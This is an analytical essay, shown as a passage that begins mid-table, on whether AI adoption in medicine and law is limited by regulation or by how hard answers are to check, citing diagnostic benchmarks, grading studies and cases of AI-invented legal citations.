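| Rules loosen, no new check | Performance stays the same, and errors keep use low | Autonomous use rises soon afterwards | Use rises, trust suffers, and performance improves slowly as records accumulate |

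Comparing one task under different rules is the best test of the institutional view, since the same models are available everywhere. But states that relax their rules may differ from the rest, for instance by having fewer doctors. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose AI's share of prescription refills goes from 12% to 30% in a state that relaxes its rules, and from 10% to 18% in a neighbouring state that doesn't. The neighbour's 8-point rise presumably comes from better models, which leaves 10 points for the rules. This estimate could still be too low, because a pharmacy chain that works in both states may follow the stricter rules everywhere.

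Bauer suggests a similar comparison within British medicine. Private providers and the National Health Service (NHS) do some of the same clinical work, but the NHS pools its liability, so an NHS provider doesn't bear the cost of its own mistakes in the same way. Bauer expects private providers to advertise their quality by accepting more liability, and NHS providers not to. Their patients differ, so researchers would need to compare similar patients.

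Comparing tasks under one set of rules is a better test of the ground-truth view. A lawyer may search contracts for clauses and advise on settlements under the same licence and insurer. If AI is far better at finding clauses, the licence can't be the reason. A difference in how much lawyers use AI for the two tasks would be harder to interpret. Bad settlement advice can cost the client far more than a missed clause, so liability may discourage lawyers more from using AI for settlements, even though the rule is the same. Researchers should therefore choose tasks with similar stakes.

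Watching what happens after a change gives the most direct evidence, but it takes time. A new tool for checking AI's work may not help if the task is inherently hard to judge. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies buy AI services, distinguishes work that is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in the tools from work that needs expert judgement whatever the tools. Better tools should raise adoption much more for the first kind of work than for the second. If a new tool failed to raise adoption, that would therefore be weak evidence about the ground-truth view unless researchers had first shown that the tool made checking easier.

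Relaxing the rules can also make work harder to check, because people lose skills that they stop using. In a model that Bauer adopts from earlier research, professionals learn by handling cases in which the AI fails, and forget when they merely approve its work. The share of cases that they must work through themselves to keep their skill is

share = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

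For radiology, Bauer assumes a forgetting rate of 0.45, a learning rate of 0.40 and an AI that fails on 10% of cases, which means radiologists would need to work through 92% of cases. If the AI failed on 30% of cases, the share would be 79%, because a worse AI gives the people checking it more practice. These figures assume that radiologists learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer taught half as much as handling a failure, the 92% would fall to 67%. But if the effect is real, a study that ended a year after the rules changed would miss part of the harm, because the professionals checking the AI's work would still have most of the skill they had built up without it.

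## Medicine: how well AI performs and what counts as a right answer

Doctors do work that is easy to check, such as confirming a cancer from a biopsy report, and work that is hard to check, such as deciding whether an 88-year-old should have heart surgery, under the same licence. If missing ground truth limits AI's performance, AI should do steadily worse as the reference standard gets weaker.

### Four kinds of reference standard

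Medical questions fall roughly into four groups, listed here from the strongest reference standard to the weakest.

| What settles the answer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue or another definitive test | Is this lump cancer? | Only patients who had the test have an answer |
| Later events | Will this patient need intensive care tonight? | Treatment changes the events |
| Agreement among experts | Is this treatment plan sound? | Experts disagree, and can be wrong together |
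| Nothing | Would this frail patient have lived longer without surgery? | Nobody sees the other outcome |

Even a biopsy doesn't always settle a diagnosis, because in borderline cases the "true" answer is itself an expert panel's opinion. In a 2015 study by the physician Joann Elmore and colleagues, 115 US pathologists read breast biopsies and matched an expert panel's diagnoses about 75% of the time. They agreed with the panel on 96% of readings for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not yet cancer.

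Judging predictions by later events has a different problem. If software predicts that a patient will collapse and the nurses prevent it, the record shows no collapse, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

### Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis

The most striking recent results come from cases with a strong standard for the right answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences. These are teaching cases in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling illness and a pathologist or a definitive test usually reveals the answer. *Science* published a later version of the Microsoft team's work in October 2026.

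Older tests gave a model the whole case in a neat summary, which does much of a doctor's work in advance. Here the doctor or model had to find the information:

1. The doctor or model reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A second model, which holds the full case file, supplies only the findings they asked for.
3. They commit to one diagnosis.
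4. A third model compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
5. Software adds up the bill, at $300 per visit plus a large US health system's prices for the tests.

In the 2025 version, 21 generalist doctors with a median of 12 years' experience worked on the 56 newest cases. They could not use search engines or other references because the published answers are online. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the work.

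| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheapest of these settings | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, standard setting | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, but Nori and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 newest, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Memorisation probably doesn't either, because the journal published most of those 56 after the models' training data ended. Much stronger models have come out since o3.

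The doctors scored higher when they could consult references. In the *Science* version, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. References thus reduced the system's advantage from about four times the doctors' accuracy to a little over twice. The doctors also worked alone, and Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, although a family doctor who suspects a rare tumour sends the patient to a specialist. The comparison is fair for a remote clinic with one generalist, but much less so for a large hospital.

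The automatic grading seems reliable. Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Cohen's kappa, where chance agreement again counts as 0, was 0.87 for the doctors' diagnoses and 0.70 for the AI's. The 0.70 looks worse than it is, because a few disagreements lower kappa a lot when nearly every answer is right. For example, if two graders each pass 85 of 100 diagnoses and agree on 92, they would agree on about 74.5 by chance. Their agreement is therefore 17.5 points above chance out of a possible 25.5, which gives a kappa of 0.69.

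However, the graders could see the published diagnosis. Agreeing on whether an answer such as "bacterial endocarditis" matches that diagnosis is far easier than agreeing on what is wrong with a patient.

A more serious limitation is that no patient in the published cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. That matters in ordinary practice, where most headaches are not signs of serious disease. The model with access to the case file also made up plausible results for tests that the published report didn't mention. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. Still, made-up results that fit the case are probably easier to interpret than real ones, which often include odd findings that turn out not to matter.

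### What accurate diagnosis costs

Costs with the o3 model alone were 2.6 times as high as with the doctors. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes another study, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended for 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. MAI-DxO's savings therefore seem to come from how Microsoft organised the model, not from the model itself.

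In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 settled on an antibiotic's side effects as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The simulated panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed it with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

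Over-ordering may be a small example of the ground-truth problem. Developers can train a system on cases with known diagnoses, but they have no answer key for whether a particular scan was worth doing. Microsoft had to put a price on each test before anyone could score a system for thrift. The doctors' low bills are also partly misleading, because the benchmark leaves out costs after the diagnosis. A doctor who gives up early and guesses wrong has a low bill, though the patient may need far more care later.

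### Ordinary emergency cases

The *Science* version added 325 emergency department admissions, which are closer to everyday medicine. Their standard for a right answer is weaker, though, because it is the diagnosis in the hospital's record rather than one a journal chose for its certainty. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports scores of 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for the doctors on these admissions. Compared with the journal cases, the system scored about three points lower and the doctors scored nearly 11 points higher, presumably because the illnesses were more familiar to them.

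MIRA, a system from TU Dresden and other institutions, works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it can choose from more than 85,000 options to order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit patients. Its developers tested it on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, while a second AI agent played the patient, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Nature Asia reports that MIRA's diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians. The team also found that its treatment decisions were safe and followed guidelines, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

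MIRA's lead over doctors is about 10 points, whereas MAI-DxO's on emergency cases is about 33. Most of that difference comes from the doctors, because the two groups scored 31 points apart while the two AI systems were within eight points of each other. The comparison doctors in the MIRA study included four board-certified physicians, who outperformed a mixed group of certified physicians and residents, according to Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. The studies may also have differed in case selection and strictness of grading. Claims such as "twice as accurate as doctors" depend at least as much on the doctors and the test as on the AI.

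Using old records creates two further problems. If the recorded diagnosis was wrong, a system that correctly identified the patient's illness is marked wrong. The simulated patient can also report only what the record contains. The real doctor had already decided which symptoms to ask about and which to record, so the record points towards the diagnosis in a way that a confused patient does not. The doctors in the study had the same advantage, so the task was probably easier for both them and the system than real practice.

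Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real patients' cases at three points, from triage to admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

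### Tasks with weaker standards

Some evidence suggests that models do worse where the standard for a right answer is weaker, as the ground-truth view predicts. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor considers before the tests come back. A biopsy can confirm the final diagnosis, but it can't show which other conditions a sensible doctor should have considered on the first day.

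But the gap could have other causes. The list is harder to get fully right because it comes early, when there is less information, and has several right entries instead of one. A model could also be poor at listing alternatives in the format the researchers wanted. MAI-DxO had to keep a ranked list of three likely diagnoses throughout each case and did very well, so the weakness seems fairly easy to work around.

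Management questions, such as whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation, usually have an even weaker standard for what counts as a right answer. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a Stanford-led study in which a chatbot answered complicated management questions better than doctors using internet searches and medical references. The Decoder reports that Google's medical system, AMIE, produced more accurate treatment and testing plans than the doctors it was compared with.

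These results seem to count against the view that missing ground truth limits performance. If models had learned little about treatment choices because nobody could score those choices, doctors should still outperform the models. One reply is that the models may have learned from the large medical literature, where doctors have already worked out many of the answers. Another is that the scores don't measure what they seem to.

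An unreliable answer key can distort a model's score. Suppose an expert panel writes the answer key for a set of yes-or-no treatment questions and is right 85% of the time. The model's score is how often it agrees with the panel, so it gets credit even when both are wrong.

| Model | Truly right | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's | 95% | 81.5% |
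| B, whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's | 85% | 74.5% |
| C, which makes exactly the panel's mistakes | 85% | 100% |

Model A is ten points better than model B but scores only seven points higher. Model C is no better than B but gets full marks. An excellent model can therefore get a mediocre score while a model that has learned to imitate experts gets a perfect one. The risk is greatest when developers train on criteria written by the same kind of experts who write the test, as with the health rubrics described earlier.

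On current evidence, medical AI's scores fall only slightly as the reference answers become less reliable, and AI often still outperforms doctors. But the scores also become much less informative. The fall from 83% on journal cases to 80% on emergency cases could reflect weaker performance, errors in the hospital records or different illnesses. The strong ground-truth view, that AI is bad at medicine because medicine lacks right answers, is therefore probably wrong for diagnosis. It is hard to test for treatment choices, because a shortage of right answers that made a model worse would also make its performance hard to score.

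### Results in real care

When the reference answers used to test a medical AI are unreliable, researchers can instead measure whether patients do better when the AI is used. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a hospital alert system that Nahass and colleagues evaluated. When the software flagged an inpatient as deteriorating, it automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. The alerts were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team.

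This result is encouraging on the outcome that matters most, but the association could have other causes, such as better staffing over the same period. The extra calls may also explain some of the benefit, because some patients will do better when a skilled team visits more of them, even if the software chooses them poorly.

The system is also a modest example of autonomous use, since no doctor had to approve the call. This seems to have been acceptable because the software only summoned people, and a mistaken alert meant an unnecessary walk for the team.

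AI has a similar record in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes a tool studied by Taylor and colleagues. Nurses using it were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The hospital soon learns which patients needed critical care, so triage decisions can be checked against what happened. Prediction tools can also learn from thousands of these outcomes without anyone labeling them by hand.

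An accurate tool can still fail because doctors stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less and less as their shifts went on, and attributes the decline to exhaustion. Licensing and missing ground truth don't explain the decline, since neither changes during a shift. The automatic alerts avoided this problem because nobody had to remember to open them.

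The alert and triage systems make narrow predictions that a hospital can soon check, and they have results from working wards. MAI-DxO and MIRA do much more of a doctor's job, but their results come from simulations. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers behind the Harvard and Beth Israel study, makes the same distinction in an interview with Narang (2026), saying that deploying such a model doesn't mean that it improves patient care and that he thinks of it more as a second set of eyes.

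### Whether AI would do better alone

In August 2026, *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, published an essay arguing that the second set of eyes may soon be the human's, and not worth having. The authors, as Medical Economics lists them, are Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument, in the opening that Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces, has three steps:

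1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five thinking tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who reviews its work will make the results worse.

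The third step follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right in 88 of 100 cases, about MIRA's rate. A reviewing doctor corrects five of the 12 errors but also overrules seven of the 88 right answers, leaving 86 right answers. To improve on the AI, the doctor must overrule fewer than five right answers, or about 6% of them. If the AI improves to 96 right answers and the doctor still catches the same share of its errors, that limit falls to under 2%. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, even if the doctor reviews as well as before.

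Whether doctors stay under that limit depends on whether they can check an answer when they use it. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis and can order a quick, decisive test will fix errors and rarely change a right answer to a wrong one. A doctor who disagrees about how aggressively to treat a frail patient has no such test and can only weigh one opinion against another. By this reasoning, the case for removing the doctor is strongest where answers are hard to check, which is also where the evidence that AI is better is weakest.

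The Stanford study found no measurable difference in performance between doctors who used the chatbot and the chatbot working alone. This doesn't support the claim that human review makes the chatbot's answers worse, and it also counts against the idea that a person and a machine together always do best.

The five tasks also have very different standards. Prescribing "guideline-concordant" treatment means doing what an expert panel recommended, so a system can follow the guidelines perfectly and still do badly for patients with combinations of illnesses that the guidelines don't cover. Much of the recent evidence on the other tasks comes from simulations like Microsoft's and MIRA's. According to its opening, the essay bases its conclusion on a review of all articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024, but even a large number of simulations can't show how treated patients fare.

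EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that many practising physicians reject the essay's conclusion. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists doctors, and the American College of Physicians wants to limit AI to a supporting role. Both groups represent people whose work is at stake. On the other side, Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

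The physician Sumant Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, arguing that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution. Health researchers traditionally separate the structure of care (staff and equipment), its process (what clinicians do) and its outcomes (what happens to patients). A correct diagnosis is part of the process. It helps only if somebody acts on it in time, the patient accepts the treatment and the treatment works, so a ten-point lead in diagnosis could produce a much smaller gain in health.

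Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to work autonomously in some clinical workflows by 2030, though epocrates notes that payment, regulation and liability are all still designed around a clinician.

The next test will probably not settle the dispute. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, says that the study will test the system's triage of people in emergency waiting rooms. Real patients will make the test far more realistic than the journal cases, but agreement with physicians is a weaker standard than a pathologist's report. Where the system and the physicians disagree, the comparison alone won't show which was right. The researchers would have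 to follow the patients and find out what was wrong with them.

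## Law: how well AI performs and what counts as a right answer

A judge's ruling is law's closest equivalent to a pathologist's report, but judges never rule on most legal work. Some legal questions still have firm answers, so legal tasks vary in how easy they are to check at least as much as medical tasks do.

### Legal tasks ranked by how easy they are to check

| Question | What gives the answer | How long a check takes |
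|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A search in a database of cases | Seconds |
| Does the contract contain this clause? | The text of the contract | Minutes |
| Does this rule apply to these facts? | A court, if the dispute gets that far, and otherwise expert opinion | Hours |
| Is this brief persuasive? | Other lawyers' opinions | Hours, with several readers |
| Was this strategy wise? | Nothing | No check exists |

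Whether a legal rule applies can be very easy or very hard to decide. A calendar is enough to tell whether an appeal missed a 30-day deadline, but a jury may split over whether a driver took reasonable care. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes writing legal rules in a formal language, so that a program could check a legal argument much as a proof checker checks mathematics, and could also score a model's attempts during training. This would probably work for deadlines and tax thresholds. It would help much less with reasonable care, because someone would first have to define the phrase formally, and its meaning is usually what the parties are arguing about.

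*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how to catch several kinds of error that can appear in a single brief. A free lookup tool catches an invented case, but somebody has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point. A citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case, catches outdated law, but the established citators require a paid subscription. To spot a weak argument, a lawyer has to know the client and the case.

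### Why a court's decision is a poor label

Developers could in principle train a model on court decisions by rewarding it whenever its side wins, but most lawsuits end without a decision on who was right, often because the parties settle. Judges also get a disproportionate share of the close cases, because when both sides can see who would win, they can save legal fees by settling. A model trained on rulings would therefore learn little about the strong and hopeless claims that lawyers also have to assess.

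Judges also disagree. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a US appeal over an interest rate in a bankruptcy, in which one side's brief contained many wrong citations, including invented ones. The majority reminded the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. A model trained on rulings like this would learn from a label that depended on which judges were on the panel, even though they had all seen the same brief.

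The opposing lawyer's skill adds more noise, because the same brief may win against a careless lawyer and lose against a good one. Suppose one version of a model writes briefs that win 50% of cases and a better version wins 55%. Researchers would need about 1,560 decided cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one lawsuit in ten ended in a decision, they would need about 31,000 lawsuits in total, each lasting months or years. Comparing two programming models would take as many attempts, but the tests could run overnight.

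Even a clear win doesn't show which of the brief's arguments persuaded the judge, or whether a shorter brief would have won too.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

Researchers therefore usually rely on lawyers' opinions, which vary a good deal. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a 1968 study that asked 17 professors at US law schools to mark one set of essays, with no guide to how many points each answer deserved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the marks of any one professor had a reliability of 0.58. In Germany, where examiners mark law exams out of 18, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average.

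Averaging several graders helps. The standard formula is

reliability of k graders = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one grader. With r = 0.58, the average of 17 professors should have a reliability of 0.96, which is what the 1968 study found. Reaching 0.90 would take seven professors. Researchers can therefore get something close to ground truth for a legal essay by paying seven experts to read it. That is affordable for a test with a few hundred answers but not for a training run with 320,000, like the medical one described earlier.

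Averaging also doesn't resolve real disagreements over what counts as a good answer. In a Thai bar exam study that Nagl reviews, three examiners differed on a point that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. A model trained on such grades would learn to treat the minority's reading as wrong.

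AI graders seem to agree with lawyers about as well as lawyers agree with each other. On one test of legal research, attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64, and AI graders agreed with the majority of three attorneys at 0.71 to 0.73. This comparison favors the AI graders, because a majority judgment is more consistent than a single attorney's.

AI graders can also miss errors that lawyers consider fatal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o graded the three judgments they wrote, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them between 85 and 90 points out of 100, according to Nagl, while the official committee had failed all three with 8 to 37 points. Much of the gap came from GPT-4o's very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the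 flow of the argument. Three judgments are a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but training on such grades would amplify a bias like this.

Lawyers find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score one. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced AI answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality and had practising attorneys judge them. When the attorneys chose between pairs of answers, their choices recovered the order of the three levels almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.91), but their rubric scores barely recovered it (0.15). The pairwise result depends on pooling about 51 choices per task, since the win rate for a single choice was only 0.67. Nagl points out that the levels were artificial and differed in every respect at once. Two real briefs, each with its own strengths, would be harder to rank.

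### What models score on legal tests

Early results fitted the ground-truth view well. In one study that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' scores on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but had no effect on their essay scores. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored at about the 42nd percentile on the essays and the 62nd on the exam as a whole.

LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks, mostly short questions with a fixed answer. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking with 88.56%. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, so a year and a half of progress added about four points. The remaining questions may be very hard, or some of the fixed answers may be wrong or open to argument. If one in ten were wrong, a lawyer who answered every question correctly would score about 90%.

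Scores also depend heavily on who chooses the questions. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues) describes an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters legal research tool hallucinated (stated false things as fact) on 33% of questions. The company replied that its own tests showed a 10% error rate. Outsiders can't tell why the figures differ, because they don't know how the company built its test. Another vendor advertised over 94% accuracy on a test so easy that simple word-counting programs get almost everything right.

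EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that Vals AI has also tested 23 AI systems as a first contact for people with civil legal problems. The 252 published scenarios involved the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, the systems could search the web and ask questions, and an automatic grader applied rubrics from legal experts. The systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law but only 30% to 50% of those for pointing people to a specific local service, such as a legal aid office. The best overall score was 76.37%, below the 80% Vals AI set as the threshold for a dependable first contact.

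If performance depended mainly on how easily answers can be checked, these results would be reversed. One phone call can establish whether a legal aid office serves a particular county, whereas what makes a good explanation of eviction law is partly a matter of opinion. The systems probably did badly on local services because information about them is scattered and goes out of date, and nearly all the systems usually fell back on national directories. Poor access to data explains these failures better than missing ground truth does, although nobody is deliberately keeping the data closed.

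On at least one test of legal research, AI products matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Vals AI gave 200 US research questions to four AI products and a control group of lawyers, according to its *Industry Reports*.

A surprising result comes from a task with no answer key. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contracts students might ask in office hours. AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions, and the researchers matched the AI answers to the professors' in length and structure. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answers 75% of the time, and the AI answers did about as well as those of the best professor. The professors flagged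 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*.

This counts against the idea that AI is weak wherever experts have to use judgement. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says law often has no right answer, and that the study tested whether AI could meet the standard lawyers apply to each other's arguments. But readers' preferences are weaker evidence than a check against correct answers, since readers may favour clear writing over sound law. The questions also came from an introductory subject where much of the law is settled, and the answers were short.

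The blind design was important. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students gave the same two documents an average of 4.69 for correctness when told a person had written them and 4.21 when told AI had. Lawyers may therefore undervalue a draft they know came from AI, which would slow adoption even if the draft were as good as a colleague's.

AI's remaining weaknesses show up most in long assignments. Harvey, a legal AI company, used real court records to build a test of AI-written briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Briefs with these errors can look normal because the cases they cite are real.

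Overall, legal AI's scores do not fall steadily as tasks get harder to check. AI does well on short questions with fixed answers and on short explanations that only an expert can judge. It does badly at local referrals, which are easy to check, and makes serious mistakes in long briefs, which are hard to check. The length of the task and access to the right information seem to matter at least as much as checkability. The scores are also hard to compare, because 88% is the share of fixed answers AI got right and 75% is the share of comparisons it won. There is no score for strategy, so, as with treatment choices in medicine, these tests can't show whether missing ground truth has held AI back.

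### Invented citations

The best-known failure of legal AI is the invented citation, even though looking up a case is about the easiest check in law and lawyers clearly have a duty to do it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Many similar filings followed despite the publicity.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts discuss AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 entries in late December 2025. By October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the US entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The entries involving lawyers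 rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026).

Most of these entries don't record a punishment. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though some sums include legal fees. The database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, and some of the growth in entries may come from judges checking filings more closely.

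Better models still invent citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Early versions invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version, a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation in a ten-citation document is equally and independently likely to be fake, the chance of at least one fake is 12% at the GPT-4o model's rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

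AI can help with the checking too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added AI-written case summaries, some of them wrong. A GPT-5 agent that could search case databases found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found only 53% of the wrong page references, largely because the official page numbers of many cases are available only through the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis. A weaker model flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from a free database.

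Even the easiest check in law, confirming that a cited case exists, is cheap only for people with access to the records. Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, a serious obstacle for people representing themselves, many of whom don't know that AI invents cases. In Canada, where a free database covers all the country's courts, a judge wrote that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

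Most lawyers can't blame a lack of access, and some have told judges they didn't have time. One recent case suggests training doesn't solve the problem either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that a filing contained made-up quotations, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. A lookup tool would not have caught this error because the cases were real.

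The incentives to check are also fairly weak. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300, and an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a penalty. At the median penalty, the expected loss is $30. Damage to the lawyer's reputation could cost far more, but a lawyer rushing to meet a deadline may not think about that. Lawyers may therefore skip even an easy check, and liability has neither kept them away from AI nor made all of them careful.

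### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers who do check everything may lose the time AI saved them. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI is disconnected from reality and opaque, while lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead the court. Yuvaraj concludes that any gain in efficiency correspondingly increases the need to check the output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible.

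Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument rests on no robust new evidence, and that firms adopt AI to save time on parts of a file, not to do everything. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) points out that low-stakes tasks need little checking while core legal work needs a lot, so the paradox should apply to some tasks much more than others.

Controlled experiments only partly support the argument. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned 60 law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 127 law students and newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% on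 five of the six tasks but introduced some hallucinations. A legal tool that retrieved real sources raised productivity by 38% to 115%, and students using it produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI.

These gains leave limited time for extra checking. Suppose a memo takes four hours without AI and cites ten cases. Suppose also that confirming a case exists takes one minute, reading it properly takes ten minutes, and the o1-preview gains are purely time saved.

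| Minutes for the memo | Smallest gain (34%) | Largest gain (140%) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 240 |
| With AI, no extra checking | 179 | 100 |
| With AI, confirming that all ten cases exist | 189 | 110 |
| With AI, also reading all ten cases | 289 | 210 |

If the lawyer only has to confirm that the cases exist, AI saves time in both columns. If the lawyer has to read every case, AI adds 49 minutes in one column and saves 30 in the other. Yuvaraj's argument is plausible for research memos and court filings, where a lawyer working by hand would have read the cases anyway, but much less plausible for a routine letter that the lawyer can check quickly. The table probably makes AI look slightly slower than it is, because the students' times already included some checking. But the students had no clients or judge to answer to, so they may have checked less than a careful lawyer would.

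The experiments also can't show what lawyers do in practice. Heavy use of AI among British lawyers could mean that AI saves them time even after proper checking, or that many of them check its output too little.

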